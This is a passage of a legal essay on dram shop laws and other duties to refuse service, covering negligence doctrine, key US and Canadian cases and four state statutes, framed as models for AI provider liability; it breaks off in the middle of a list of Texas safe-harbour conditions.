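# Dram Shop Laws and Other Duties to Refuse Service as Models for AI Liability

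## When the law blames one person for another's wrong

A dram shop law is a statute or court rule that makes a seller of alcohol liable for the harm a customer causes when the seller should have refused to serve him. It is the best-known example of a duty to refuse, a legal obligation to refuse a sale or service when the customer is likely to cause harm with it. American pharmacists have such a duty when a prescription looks suspect, and gun dealers have one when they know a buyer is dangerous. Plaintiffs and legislators now argue over whether an AI provider, a company that runs an AI system for users and can refuse requests or close accounts, has a similar duty when a user plans to hurt someone.

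A bartender pours another whisky for a man who can barely stand. A pharmacist fills a customer's fourth opioid prescription of the month, all four from different doctors. A gun dealer sells a pistol to a man who says, while choosing it, that his neighbour will be sorry. A chatbot answers a user who types his neighbour's name with a question about getting into a locked house. The four situations are much the same, and in each, someone the seller never met is dead by the next morning.

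A Florida appeals court heard a case close to the gun-shop version in 1978. A dealer had sold a rifle to a woman who behaved oddly and unsafely in the store, and she killed someone with it shortly afterwards. *The Negligent Commercial Transaction Tort* (1988), a note in the Duke Law Journal, reports that the victim's estate lost its claim under a statute against selling weapons to minors and people of unsound mind, but that the court let it sue the dealer for ordinary negligence.

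The customer is clearly to blame in these cases, but whether the seller must also pay is harder to decide, because American courts start from a rule that favours the seller.

### The parts of a negligence claim

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone to whom the defendant owed that care. Justice Gould, writing for the Arizona Supreme Court in *Ernest Quiroz Et Ux v. Alcoa Inc* (2018), listed four things a plaintiff must prove: a duty to meet some standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach (factual cause) and that the harm is closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct for a court to hold the defendant responsible (proximate cause).

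Breach is the easiest of these to put into numbers. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge owner's carelessness, Judge Learned Hand made the answer depend on three quantities: the probability P that injury will occur, the size L of the loss if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless when

B < P × L.

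In an invented example, one in every 10,000 gun buyers who make threats against a neighbour while in the shop goes on to kill someone, and the loss is $5 million. P × L is then $500 per sale. If refusing such a buyer costs $60, counting both the dealer's lost profit and the annoyance to the many buyers who didn't mean their threats, the dealer should refuse. For a buyer who gives no sign of trouble, P might be one in 10 million, so P × L is 50 cents and the dealer may sell. A red flag, the warning sign that obliges a seller to inquire further or refuse, matters because it raises P.

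B can include things without a price. Robert Rabin's *The Duty Concept in Negligence Law* (2001) gives the example of baseball clubs, which could protect every spectator from stray balls with netting but would spoil the open-air game that people come to see. The benefit of a precaution is only the part of the risk that it removes. If nine out of ten refused buyers would find a gun elsewhere, refusal averts $50 of expected loss, so the formula no longer requires it at a cost of $60.

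That last difficulty arises again with causation. Geistfeld (2001), in *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)*, argued that a negligent dealer will usually escape liability because the criminal, if turned away, would probably have got a gun on the unregulated secondary market. Courts had not settled whether to reason this way. If they do, Geistfeld pointed out, many dealers will find it profitable to ignore their duty, since breaching it costs them nothing.

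### Creating a risk and failing to prevent one

Breach and causation matter only if the defendant owed a duty, and by default no one has a duty to stop a third person from doing harm. Rabin gives the example of a bartender who hears a customer say he means to hurt a particular person. A warning would take the bartender almost no effort. Even so, Rabin thought it safe to say that no court would require the bartender to give one, although California's highest court had required a psychotherapist to do so. The burden of warning, the probability of harm and the size of the loss (B, P and L) are about the same in both cases, so the difference lies in the duty.

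Judges decide whether a duty exists for a whole category of cases, while juries decide whether a particular defendant breached that duty, so long as reasonable jurors could disagree. A ruling of no duty can therefore end a lawsuit before anyone hears evidence about how careless the seller was.

The law also has a rule that sounds like the opposite of the no-duty rule, which is that everyone must take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risk. In a New Hampshire opinion reprinted in CALI's teaching text *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, the court treats a suit over a landlord's failure to secure tenants against criminal attack as a case where the two rules meet. The usual way to reconcile them is to ask whether the defendant created the danger (misfeasance) or merely failed to prevent it (nonfeasance).

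Often the same conduct fits both descriptions. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a Supreme Court of Canada case, a couple held a New Year's party where guests brought their own alcohol. The hosts knew that one guest tended to drink too much, and one of them asked him as he left whether he was fit to drive. He said he was. He was probably at three times the legal limit, and on the way home he hit another car, killing one person and severely injuring three others. Zoe Childs, one of the injured, argued that the hosts had facilitated his drinking by holding the party. The court held that the guest was the one who drove drunk, so her claim was really that the hosts failed to stop him, and a host has no general duty to control an adult guest. The court left open the possibility that the law might treat a commercial seller differently.

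The line between acts and omissions is easier to draw for the sellers in the opening scene, at least at first. The bartender acts by pouring the drink, and the dealer acts by handing over the gun. An AI provider also acts when it answers the user's question, but not telling the police what he typed is an omission.

### Whether enabling a wrong is ordinary negligence

Scholars disagree about how much it should matter that a defendant acted. Rabin's 1999 essay "Enabling Torts" grouped together cases in which courts had held people liable for making another person's wrong possible. Rabin justified this liability by what he called, in a phrase Geistfeld quotes, a "deterrence gap". Neither punishment nor civil suits reliably reach the wrongdoer, so there is reason to put some responsibility on whoever could have made the wrong less likely.

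The Restatement (Third) of Torts gives this idea a more official form. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, writes Restatements to summarise the case law, and courts may follow them or not. Three sections matter here:

- Section 19: conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct.
- Section 34: where another person's independent act also contributed to the harm, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's own conduct wrongful.
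- Section 37: a person whose conduct has created no risk of physical harm owes no duty of care, unless one of a list of special duties applies.

*Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) objects to the combined effect of three rules. First, the no-duty rule in section 37 protects only people who played no part in creating the risk, so everyone else owes the general duty of care. Second, section 19 extends that duty to the risk that other people will behave badly. Third, if that risk comes about, a jury divides the damages between the enabler and the wrongdoer by percentage.

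Section 34 provides only one narrow way to avoid liability. If a manufacturing defect stalls a car on a railway crossing, and a train driver sees it in time to stop but hits it out of malice, the carmaker is not liable because the event was too freakish to count among the risks of building a defective car. The same reasoning would apply if a sinkhole had swallowed the car, so the driver's malice does not in itself relieve the carmaker of liability.

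Much depends on what "creating a risk" means. Stapleton (2009), in the same symposium, observed that the phrase only "superficially" appears to separate cases where there is a duty from cases where there is none.

Goldberg and Zipursky apply the three sections to ordinary situations and compare the results with decided cases. If someone cosigns a car loan for a friend they know is prone to road rage, then under the Restatement anyone the friend hits in a rage could sue the cosigner. Yet in 1995 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected such a claim against a father who had cosigned for his son, even assuming he knew the son drove carelessly. An Illinois appeals court later rejected a similar claim against a bank that had lent to a driver with a history of moving violations. In another of their examples, a website lets strangers arrange services and does not monitor what they arrange. If a customer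 robs a masseuse he found there, the site could be liable to her.

Their fertiliser example comes from the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the building, sued the makers of fertiliser that the terrorists had allegedly turned into the bomb. According to the complaint, the makers knew of earlier bombings and could have made their product non-detonable at little extra cost, with a process that anyone had been free to use since 1985. The Port Authority also argued that the makers should have told distributors to confirm that buyers had lawful purposes, which is close to a duty to refuse. Because the precaution was so cheap and the loss so large, a jury applying Hand's formula might well have found a breach.

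Circuit Judge Roth (1999), in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, upheld the dismissal of the whole case on the pleadings, so it never reached a jury. She held that the fertiliser was a raw material, harmless until the terrorists altered it, and that manufacturers have no duty to prevent a criminal misuse entirely foreign to a product's purpose. She also found no proximate cause, because the terrorists' acts broke the chain of causation. She could find no case that supported a duty to warn the distributors, and she agreed with the trial judge that people so determined would probably have got their materials anyway.

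*Arcadian* is a less clear example for Goldberg and Zipursky than the cosigner. Roth's ruling had to hold under the law of two states. Under New Jersey law a foreseeable misuse can make a manufacturer liable, so she had to hold that the bombing was unforeseeable. She reasoned that one accidental explosion fifty years earlier, one domestic attack almost thirty years earlier and scattered incidents abroad made it no more than a remote possibility. But if the bombing was unforeseeable, the makers would have escaped liability under section 34 too. Only the New York half of the ruling, where foreseeability made no difference, plainly contradicts the Restatement. Judge Hoeveler, who concurred, warned that the precedent rested largely on "a slender and temporal reed", the lack of foreseeability, and that experience might in time create new duties. A fertiliser maker facing the same suit today would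 struggle to argue that such a bombing was unforeseeable.

### The grounds that Goldberg and Zipursky accept

Goldberg and Zipursky identify three grounds on which courts hold one person liable for another's wrong, and they think a judge should consider these grounds in order.

The first type of case is concurrent negligence. Suppose a speeding driver wrecks her car and leaves it jutting into the road, and a minute later an inattentive driver bounces off it into a pedestrian. Both drivers are liable. The first driver's speeding endangered pedestrians whether or not anyone else drove badly, so the second driver's fault does not excuse her.

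If that does not fit, the judge asks whether the wrong can be attributed to the background actor, as it can when one person hires another to attack someone, knowingly gives him substantial help, or races him on a public road. A Colorado court allowed such a claim against a car dealer who had used sham sales to supply cars to a driver he knew to be very dangerous. If the wrong cannot be attributed to the background actor, the plaintiff must show that he had an affirmative duty to protect her. That duty may come from his relationship with the victim, as a railway's does with its passenger, or from something like custody over the wrongdoer, as a prison has over its inmates. Goldberg and Zipursky class negligent entrustment, which is supplying a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it, as a variant based on owning the thing.

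Under this scheme, a plaintiff could hold the sellers in the opening scene liable only through an affirmative duty or a statute. None of the sellers was concurrently negligent, because the danger to the stranger came entirely from what the customer might do next, and none was the customer's partner. Goldberg and Zipursky regard dram shop laws as statutes that create such liability. In their view, these laws deliberately depart from the common law and so prove nothing about negligence in general.

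Rabin disagrees with Goldberg and Zipursky partly over how to read old cases. Rabin treated *Hines v. Garrett*, a 1921 Virginia decision, as an early example of enabling liability. A railway had put a woman off its train at an unsafe place between stops, and men raped her as she walked to the station. The court held that the men's crime did not excuse the railway, because the railway's alleged negligence was exposing her to such a crime. Goldberg and Zipursky point out that Rabin left out the next sentence of the opinion, which concerns a carrier's settled duty to protect its passengers. On their reading, a passer-by in the same danger would have had no claim.

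Their version seems to describe better what most courts do. Even the Restatement's own drafters concede that about twice as many states bar suits as allow them against a car owner who left the keys in the car, when a thief steals it and then injures someone. Arizona's highest court rejected the Restatement's approach to duty outright in 2018. But *The Negligent Commercial Transaction Tort* collects decisions from the 1960s to the 1980s that let injured people sue merchants for selling or leasing cars, petrol, cranes and tar kettles to unfit customers. Several of the Californian decisions never entered the official reports, however, so they have little force as precedent.

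The two camps are closer than they sound on what courts could do. Rabin calls duty a "two-sided coin" that judges have used to widen liability as well as to limit it, and he doubts that doctrine often dictates the result. Goldberg and Zipursky agree that appellate courts have the power to recognise new affirmative duties. The disagreement is over the default rule. If the Restatement is right, an injured stranger can go to a jury unless the seller persuades a judge to make an exception. If Goldberg and Zipursky are right, the stranger must first persuade the judge to recognise a duty.

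### What the seller knew

Once there is a duty, the next dispute is usually about the seller's state of mind. The possibilities run from the easiest for a plaintiff to prove to the hardest:

| State of mind | What the plaintiff must prove | At the gun counter |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge required | The sale and the harm | The buyer seemed perfectly calm |
| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable seller would have known | The buyer made threats within earshot, but the dealer was not listening |
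| Wilful blindness | The seller thought the danger probable and avoided confirming it | The dealer cut the buyer off: better not to hear what the gun is for |
| Actual knowledge | The seller in fact knew | The dealer heard the threat and believed it |
| Intent to help | The seller meant the wrong to succeed | The dealer picked out a pistol to suit the plan |

Many early dram shop laws imposed strict liability, which requires no proof of knowledge. Geistfeld considered strict liability the obvious alternative where negligence suits fail on causation, but he decided against it for gun makers because of the weight tort law gives to self-defence.

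Constructive knowledge is the usual standard in negligence, but its wording varies. The previous Restatement, the Second, has two rules on supplying things to dangerous people. Section 308 applies to someone who "knows or should know" of the danger, and section 390 applies to someone who "knows or has reason to know" of it. A seller "has reason to know" when the facts she already has would lead a sensible person to infer the danger. "Should know" can also require her to find out. Which phrase applies could decide a case against a business that holds a great deal of information about its customers but looks at little of it.

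Courts often treat wilful blindness as equal to actual knowledge. Otherwise, a seller could escape a rule that requires actual knowledge by deliberately not asking. To be wilfully blind, the seller must have suspected the truth and chosen not to look; carelessness is not enough.

A worse state of mind does not by itself create a duty. Most states that have considered the point hold that selling a car outright is not negligent entrustment, whatever the seller knew about the driver. In *Arcadian*, the makers' alleged awareness of earlier bombings did not help the Port Authority under New Jersey law, because the test was what the industry could reasonably have anticipated, not what a particular company actually foresaw.

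### Safe harbours and immunities

Legislators and courts can also protect a seller who would otherwise be liable. One way is a safe harbour, which protects a defendant who took specified precautions. A baseball club, for example, meets its duty by putting a modest amount of screening behind the backstop, and no jury will weigh the cost of netting the rest of the ground. The club knows in advance what it must do, but it has no legal reason to do more, even if the extra netting would pass Hand's test.

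An immunity bars a class of lawsuits whatever precautions the defendant took, subject to listed exceptions. The Port Authority, which lost its suit against the fertiliser makers, later benefited from one when victims of the bombing sued it over the garage where the bomb went off. In one appeal, Presiding Justice Lippman described how the terrorists drove their van in without meeting an attendant or a gate. JURIST's *Port Authority not liable for 1993 World Trade Center bombing* (2011) reports that the litigation ended when New York's highest court found the Port Authority immune. The plaintiffs had argued that governmental immunity should not cover a car park, because running one is a business like any other. The court held that the failure to secure the garage was mainly a matter of how to allocate police resources, which is a governmental decision. The missing gate did not affect this immunity,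 but it could have disqualified the Port Authority from a safe harbour.

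## Bars and dram shop laws

For most of American history, bars were nearly immune from liability for harm their drunk customers caused. If a bartender kept serving a man he knew would drive home, and the man killed someone on the way, the victim's family could sue only the driver in most states. Judges reasoned that the proximate cause of the harm was the customer's choice to drink, and that the sale was too remote a cause to make the bar liable.

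In *Vesely v. Sager*, Chief Justice Wright (1971) traced the rule in California to an aside in a 1921 decision by the state's highest court. A railway had put a drunk passenger off its train, and another train had apparently then hit him. The judges remarked that selling him whiskey would come nearer to causing his injuries than ejecting him did, but that courts did not treat even the sale as a proximate cause. Later courts followed the remark as precedent. In 1955 a widow lost her case because of the rule. She alleged that she had repeatedly asked a tavern not to get her husband drunk, because drink made him pick fights. The tavern served him anyway, and he died after a fall in a brawl.

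Legislators had acted before judges did. During the temperance campaigns of the nineteenth century, many states passed civil damage laws, the first dram shop statutes, which let injured people sue the seller. *Rappaport v. Nichols* (Justice Jacobs, 1959) discusses one that Pennsylvania passed in 1854, which made anyone who wrongfully served a minor responsible for injuries "in consequence of such furnishing". A century later, Pennsylvania's highest court concluded that those words covered a car crash. The judges reasoned that if a drunken boy staggers out of a saloon and falls on a child, the child's injury is plainly a consequence of the drink, and that the same is true if he hits her with a car.

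New Jersey had a strict-liability law of this kind during Prohibition and repealed it in 1934. By 1971 twenty states had some form of dram shop statute, and in most of the others the old rule still protected bars from liability.

### Rappaport and Vesely

One night in November 1957, Robert Nichols, who had just turned eighteen, went to four taverns in Newark, none of which could lawfully serve him. He left the last one at about 2 a.m. in his mother's car. Within twenty minutes he hit a car driven by Arthur Rappaport, who died of his injuries. Selma Rappaport sued the taverns. New Jersey no longer had a dram shop statute, so she had to rely on ordinary negligence. The trial judge ruled against her without a trial.

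New Jersey's Supreme Court unanimously reversed him in 1959. Jacobs reasoned that a person can be negligent by creating a situation that someone else will probably make dangerous. So many people drove to and from taverns that a tavern keeper who served a drunk or a minor ought to foresee a crash. A foreseeable act by the customer does not break the chain of causation, so a jury should decide whether the taverns had caused the death. Jacobs drew support from cases about guns sold to children and, less convincingly, from suits against car owners who had left their keys inside cars that were then stolen, though most states bar such suits.

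The tavern keeper was liable only if he knew or should have known that the customer was drunk or underage, a constructive-knowledge standard. Selling to such a customer was already illegal. A jury could treat the violation as evidence of negligence, but the tavern could still argue that it had acted reasonably. Jacobs added that the case had nothing to do with private hosts. When the taverns complained of an "inconceivable" burden, he replied that they could always avoid liability by taking due care. A law review comment the next year, *New Common Law Dramshop Rule* (Cahn 1960), described the decision as contrary to the law in the vast majority of American courts.

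California followed in *Vesely*, where the facts made the old rule look especially bad. William Sager owned the Buckhorn Lodge, a roadhouse near the top of Mount Baldy. According to the complaint, he served James O'Connell from 10 p.m. until 5:15 the next morning, more than three hours past the usual closing time, even though he knew that O'Connell was very drunk and about to drive, and that the only way down was a steep, narrow, winding road. On the way down, O'Connell veered into the opposite lane and hit Miles Vesely's car.

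Wright called the old rule "patently unsound". In other negligence cases, California courts already held people liable when someone else's foreseeable act was the immediate cause of the harm, and Wright saw no reason to treat drinking differently. He based Sager's duty to Vesely on a criminal statute that made it a misdemeanour to serve "any obviously intoxicated person". Under California's evidence rules, breaking a safety statute raises a presumption of negligence if the victim belongs to the group the statute protects and suffers the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Wright concluded that this statute protected the general public.

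Sager argued that any change should come from the legislature. Wright answered that judges had made the old rule and could overturn it, and that legislators had already shown what they wanted by making the sale a crime.

Legislators disagreed, and in 1978 they amended the Civil Code to override *Vesely* and two later decisions, one of which had extended liability to private hosts. The new text declares that supplying alcohol "is not the proximate cause" of the harm a drunk person does. Serving an obviously drunk customer remained a crime. Wright had inferred from the criminal statute that legislators also wanted bars to pay damages, but either he was wrong or they had changed their minds in the seven years since *Vesely*.

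The Daily Journal's *A refresher on dram shop liability* reports that the Supreme Court of California upheld the amendments despite criticism that they were "hardly models of draftsmanship". In a later case, the court described their effect as essentially a civil immunity. Under one exception, discussed in the California Court of Appeal's *Burke v. Superior Court (Higgins)* (1982), licensed sellers are still liable if they serve an "obviously intoxicated minor".

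### Four statutes compared

The Texas Tribune's *When is a business to blame for over-serving?* (2025) reports that 42 states and Washington, D.C., have laws similar to the Texas dram shop statute. These laws differ widely in what the seller must have known to be liable.

Illinois comes closest to strict liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *235 ILCS 5/6-21* gives anyone injured by an intoxicated person a claim against a licensed seller who "causes the intoxication of such person" by selling or giving him alcohol. That wording does not mention what the seller saw, and Nolo's *Illinois Dram Shop Laws and Social Host Liability for Alcohol-Related Accidents* confirms that Illinois, unlike most other states, does not require the customer to have been visibly drunk. The drinker cannot sue, and everyone else must sue within a year.

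In exchange, the statute caps the damages. The Illinois Comptroller's *Dram Shop Liability Limits* (2026) gives the limits for judgments and settlements from January 20, 2026:

- $90,411.55 for each person who suffers injury or property damage.
- $110,503.00 for loss of support or loss of society, which means the companionship and guidance of a relative.

The Comptroller adjusts both caps for inflation every January. A family can claim for loss of support or loss of society, but not both, and all the relatives of one victim share a single cap. The jury sets the damages without knowing about the caps. The Chicago Bar Association's *Nuances of Recovery Under the Dram Shop Act* (2020) explains that if several bars served the driver, they also share one cap, so the family gets no more by suing four bars than by suing one.

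The caps also weaken a bar's incentive to be careful. Suppose one more drink for a certain customer carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a death, and the loss from a death is $5 million. Under Learned Hand's formula, the bar should refuse him if doing so costs less than $1,000. But the bar's expected liability for the family's loss of support is only about $22, so an owner who considered only damages would often serve him.

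Texas has no such cap on an ordinary claim against a bar, but it makes the claim much harder to win. Justice Boyd recounted the history in *Raoger Corporation v. Barrie Myers*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in April 2025. In June 1987 the court abandoned the old common-law rule and adopted a standard much like New Jersey's, under which a bar was liable if it served someone it knew or should have known was drunk. That same week the legislature replaced the court's standard by statute with a stricter one. The plaintiff must show that when the bar served the customer, "it was apparent to the provider" that he "was obviously intoxicated to the extent that he presented a clear danger" to himself or others.

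Under this wording, the customer must have been obviously drunk, to the point of being dangerous, and this must have been apparent to the seller at the moment of service. It isn't enough that he was drunk, or that a more attentive bartender would have realised it. The drinker can sue for his own injuries, which he can't do in Illinois. A separate safe harbour can protect an employer that trains its staff.

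Under Florida's statute, section 768.125, a person who serves an adult is generally not liable for what the adult does while drunk. The exceptions are for someone who "willfully and unlawfully" serves a person under the drinking age and someone who "knowingly serves a person habitually addicted" to alcohol. The second exception depends on what the seller knows about the customer's history. A Florida bar therefore runs less risk of a lawsuit serving a stranger who can hardly stand than serving a regular who seems sober but whom the staff know to be an alcoholic.

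That result looks perverse, but it has some logic. Under the old rule, the drinker was to blame because he chose to drink, and this reasoning is weakest for an addict. Even before *Rappaport*, the Arizona Supreme Court had let a woman sue a tavern that kept serving her husband, a habitual drunkard, relying on cases about habit-forming drugs. But this logic doesn't justify the result when the victim is a stranger on the road, who is in as much danger from an occasional drinker as from an alcoholic.

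Tennessee uses the familiar test of visible intoxication but requires a higher standard of proof. Section 57-10-101 of its code treats drinking alcohol, rather than supplying it, as the proximate cause of the harm. Section 57-10-102 makes an exception, allowing damages if a jury of twelve finds "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the sale was a proximate cause and that the seller served a visibly intoxicated person or someone known to be under 21. Civil plaintiffs normally need only show that their account is more likely than not to be true. Jurors who are 80 per cent sure that the customer was visibly drunk should therefore find against a Tennessee plaintiff, even though that level of certainty would meet the ordinary civil standard.

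### Proving what the bartender saw

In most states, a bar's liability depends on how intoxicated the driver appeared while he was there, but hours after a crash the best evidence is usually a blood test. *Raoger* shows how much a driver's test result and his appearance at the bar can differ.

Nasar Khan and a friend, Kelly Jones, went to Cadot Restaurant in Dallas one night in November 2018. Their bar tab was open for seven minutes and listed three vodka drinks and a glass of sparkling wine. Khan said he had also bought a beer with cash. He drove Jones home and went inside with her. Just after midnight he ran into the back of Barrie Myers's car, which rolled several times. At 3:06 a.m. Khan's blood alcohol concentration (BAC) was 0.139 per cent, against a legal limit of 0.08.

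The bartender thought that this reading meant eight drinks. Myers's expert put it at ten to nineteen, depending on Khan's weight. Toxicologists make such estimates with a formula named after the Swedish chemist Erik Widmark:

BAC (%) = 100 × A / (r × W) − β × t

Here A is the alcohol consumed in grams (about 14 per standard American drink), W is body weight in grams, and t is the hours since drinking began. The factor r allows for the parts of the body that absorb little alcohol, and β is the rate at which the body clears alcohol. For an average man, r is about 0.68 and β is about 0.015 points an hour. Police records gave Khan's weight as 225 pounds in one place and 250 in another. If he weighed 225 pounds and began drinking at ten o'clock, the formula gives between ten and eleven drinks, at least twice as many as he and Jones remembered him having. Either he also drank somewhere else or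 the tab was incomplete, and we can't tell which from the formula.

It also cannot show how he behaved. Khan, Jones and the restaurant's owner testified that Khan had seemed normal. The bartender did not remember the night. A police officer at the crash found Khan's speech and walk normal, and began to suspect him only after a colleague smelled alcohol. Myers's evidence to the contrary was the officer's opinion that Khan must have been showing signs of intoxication at the restaurant, the bartender's agreement that anyone would after eight drinks, and Khan's concession that, given the blood test, his server should have noticed.

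The trial court ruled for Cadot without a trial, an appeals court reversed, and the Texas Supreme Court reinstated the first ruling. In Boyd's view, all of Myers's evidence about how Khan had looked was an inference from the BAC. Even direct proof that a customer had drunk "an outrageous amount" would not be enough on its own, because liability under the statute depends on how he appeared.

A blood test can still help a plaintiff who has other evidence. Boyd gave the example of a high BAC combined with testimony from an expert that this customer, given his tolerance, would have been obviously drunk at the bar, and from witnesses that he was obviously and dangerously drunk just after he left. The inference weakens as more time passes between his leaving the bar and the witnesses seeing him. In an earlier Texas case, the plaintiff won easily because people at the bar had seen the customer stumble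 and heard him slur his words, and one companion had offered to pay for his taxi.

*Raoger* is hard to fault on its facts, because the officer at the crash had no reason to protect the restaurant and also noticed no signs of intoxication. The rule is more troubling in general, because the people who can describe a customer's last hour in a bar are mostly the staff, who may be defending a lawsuit, and his friends, who may have been drinking with him. A bartender who counts drinks and writes down her worries creates evidence for the plaintiff, so a test of what was apparent to the seller can help an employer whose bartender paid no attention and has nothing to remember.

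### Maryland's refusal to create the duty

There was much less doubt about Michael Eaton's condition when he left the Dogfish Head Alehouse in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in August 2008. He began drinking at 5 p.m. and by 10 p.m. had allegedly had fourteen beers and three other drinks. He left, came back 45 minutes later, and had three more beers and a shot of tequila. His server then refused to serve him more, and he declined an employee's offer to call a cab. He drove into the back of the Warr family's car on Interstate 270, killing ten-year-old Jazimen Warr and injuring three of her relatives.

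Maryland had no dram shop statute, so the Warrs asked its highest court to hold taverns liable without one, as New Jersey's had done in 1959. The court refused by four votes to three. Judge Battaglia (2013) wrote for the majority in *William J. Warr, Jr., et al. v. JMGM Group, LLC* that no one has a duty to control a third person without a special relationship with that person or the victim. The tavern did not control how Eaton got home, and it had no relationship with the Warrs. Foreseeability therefore made no difference, and a duty to everyone on the road would be a duty to an "indeterminate class of people".

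Battaglia relied especially on a case decided the year before, in which a longshoreman who had worked for 22 hours straight fell asleep on the drive home and injured another motorist. The court held that his employer owed the motorist no duty. Battaglia reasoned that if an employer who helps to exhaust a worker has no duty to other drivers, neither does a tavern that helps a customer get drunk.

The Warrs also pointed out that serving a visibly drunk customer is a crime in Maryland, as it was in California when Wright decided *Vesely*. Wright thought that California's law created a duty to members of the public because it protected them. Battaglia agreed that Maryland's nearly identical law protected the public, but thought it created no duty, because Maryland requires a statute to single out a particular class of people before its breach can support a negligence claim.

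In an 1882 Indiana case, a tavern keeper put an unconscious customer into his sleigh and started the horses. They ran off course, and one of the plaintiff's horses died. Maryland's court accepted in 1951 that a tavern keeper who did this might be liable for sending off the sleigh, but not for selling the drink.

Judge Adkins argued in dissent that the majority had used the wrong rule, because the special relationship requirement applies only to people who stand by and fail to prevent harm. The tavern had taken a harmless customer and made him dangerous, "drink after drink after drink". In her view, this was misfeasance, to which the ordinary duty of care applies. Maryland already held car owners liable to strangers for negligent entrustment without requiring a special relationship. The longshoreman had chosen to take the extra shifts, and his employer, unlike the tavern, had done nothing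 after he became exhausted.

She proposed a narrow duty, under which a bar would be liable only for drinks it served after a customer was visibly drunk, not for the drinks that made him drunk. Since serving those later drinks was already a crime, she thought the new duty would not add to the burden on a law-abiding bar. She quoted a West Virginia court that listed staggering, slurred or loud speech, bleary eyes and shaky hands as signs a server should look for. The court added that the number of drinks alone might put a server on notice, an inference that Texas later rejected.

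Adkins also cited research linking bar liability to fewer road deaths, and counted 34 states whose courts had expressly rejected the old rule about proximate cause. But the count includes California, where legislators had overturned *Vesely* 35 years earlier, and Texas, where a stricter statute displaced the court's standard within a week. It shows that most judges who reconsidered the old rule found it unconvincing, but the Warrs might still have lost in several of those states.

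Adkins's reading of the Restatement is stronger than the majority's. The Restatement's drafters give supplying alcohol to an attacker as an example of creating a risk, and they warn against using the special-relationship rule as the majority did. But the Restatement does not bind courts, and Battaglia's opinion comes close to the default rule that Goldberg and Zipursky defend. The majority's weakest point is its claim that a server has no control. Even if a bartender can't stop a customer from driving, she can refuse to keep serving him, which is all the Warrs asked for.

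The decision has held. The Maryland Lawyer Blog's *Dram Shop Opinion* reports that the plaintiffs also lost in a later case, about a man who died in a crash after a biker bar had allegedly overserved him. Adkins herself wrote the appeals court's opinion in that case.

### Private hosts

Battaglia worried that a duty for taverns would spread to anyone who gives a party, and in New Jersey it did, through the state Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Kelly v. Gwinnell*. Donald Gwinnell had visited his friend Joseph Zak, where, according to Zak and his wife, he drank two or three scotches in an hour or two. Zak walked him to his car, chatted with him and watched him drive away. On the way home Gwinnell hit Marie Kelly's car head-on and seriously injured her. His BAC was 0.286 per cent. Kelly's expert estimated that he had had about thirteen drinks and said he must have been showing unmistakable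 signs of drunkenness at Zak's house.

Chief Justice Wilentz held that a host who serves an adult guest, knowing that the guest is drunk and will soon be driving, is liable if the guest's drunken driving then injures someone. A plaintiff must prove more than under *Rappaport*, where a tavern was liable if it merely should have known that the customer was drunk. Wilentz accepted that the ruling might make parties less relaxed but thought it was still justified. Justice Garibaldi, dissenting, objected that hosts are worse than bartenders at judging drunkenness, often cannot keep track of what guests pour for themselves, and have no customers over whom to spread the cost of liability.

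In 1987 New Jersey's legislators replaced the *Kelly* rule with a narrower one. A host is liable only if the guest was visibly intoxicated in the host's presence, and courts must conclusively presume that a guest with a BAC below 0.10 per cent was not. A low blood test result can therefore protect a New Jersey host from liability, while a high result in Texas does little to prove that a bar is liable.

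Few other states went as far, and Canada's highest court declined to do so in *Childs*. Texas legislators left private hosts out of their statute, and the courts have refused to add them. In Illinois, someone over 21 who pays for a hotel room knowing that people under 21 will drink there illegally is liable if one of them gets drunk and injures someone. Under California Civil Code section 1714, an adult can be liable for knowingly serving alcohol to someone under 21 at home.

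Even Maryland now makes an exception of this kind. In 2016 its highest court held that adults who knowingly and wilfully let underage guests drink at their home can be liable for the resulting harm. The reasoning is consistent with *Warr* because the relevant criminal statute protects a particular class, the young. But a Maryland parent who lets teenagers drink at a party in her home may now owe a duty to other people on the road, even though a tavern that serves an adult 21 drinks owes them none.

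Adkins gave a better reason to treat bars and hosts differently. Maryland requires licensed sellers to be trained to recognise drunkenness and makes it a crime for them to serve a visibly drunk customer. Neither rule applies to people serving drinks at home.

### One evening under four laws

In a hypothetical case, a 40-year-old man who weighs 180 pounds has eight drinks in a bar between seven and eleven o'clock. By Widmark's formula, his BAC is then about 0.14 per cent, but he doesn't slur his words, and he walks steadily to his car. Ten minutes later he crosses the centre line and kills a woman, who leaves a husband and two children. A jury would put the family's loss at $2 million.

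In Illinois the family has a strong claim, because the bar sold the drinks that made him drunk, and it doesn't matter that he walked steadily. They must sue within a year and choose between claiming for loss of support and loss of society. Either way, the judge will cut the $2 million to $110,503, about 5.5%, for the three of them to share. They can claim separately for the wrecked car.

In Texas they will probably lose before trial. The bar tab proves the eight drinks and the formula gives the BAC, but without a witness who saw the customer looking drunk, they are in the same position as Myers. In Florida such testimony would not matter, because the customer was an adult and nobody at the bar knew he was an alcoholic. In Maryland the judge will dismiss the claim because the bar owed them no duty, regardless of how the man looked or how much he drank.

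Changing one fact at a time gives a different pattern of results:

| The evening | Illinois | Texas | Florida | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Claim, up to the cap | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Before the last drink, staff see that he is dangerously drunk | Claim, up to the cap | Claim | No claim | No claim |
| He seems sober, but staff know he is an alcoholic | Claim, up to the cap | No claim | Claim | No claim |
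| A friend serves him the eight drinks at home | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |

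## What bar liability does in practice: training, insurance and road deaths

A Texas family who can prove that a bartender served a dangerously drunk driver may still collect nothing from the bar. When legislators made bars liable in 1987, they also wrote a safe harbour, section 106.14 of the Texas Legislature's *Alcoholic Beverage Code*. An employee's unlawful sale does not count as the employer's act if three conditions hold:

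- The employer requires its employees to attend a training programme approved by the state's alcohol commission.
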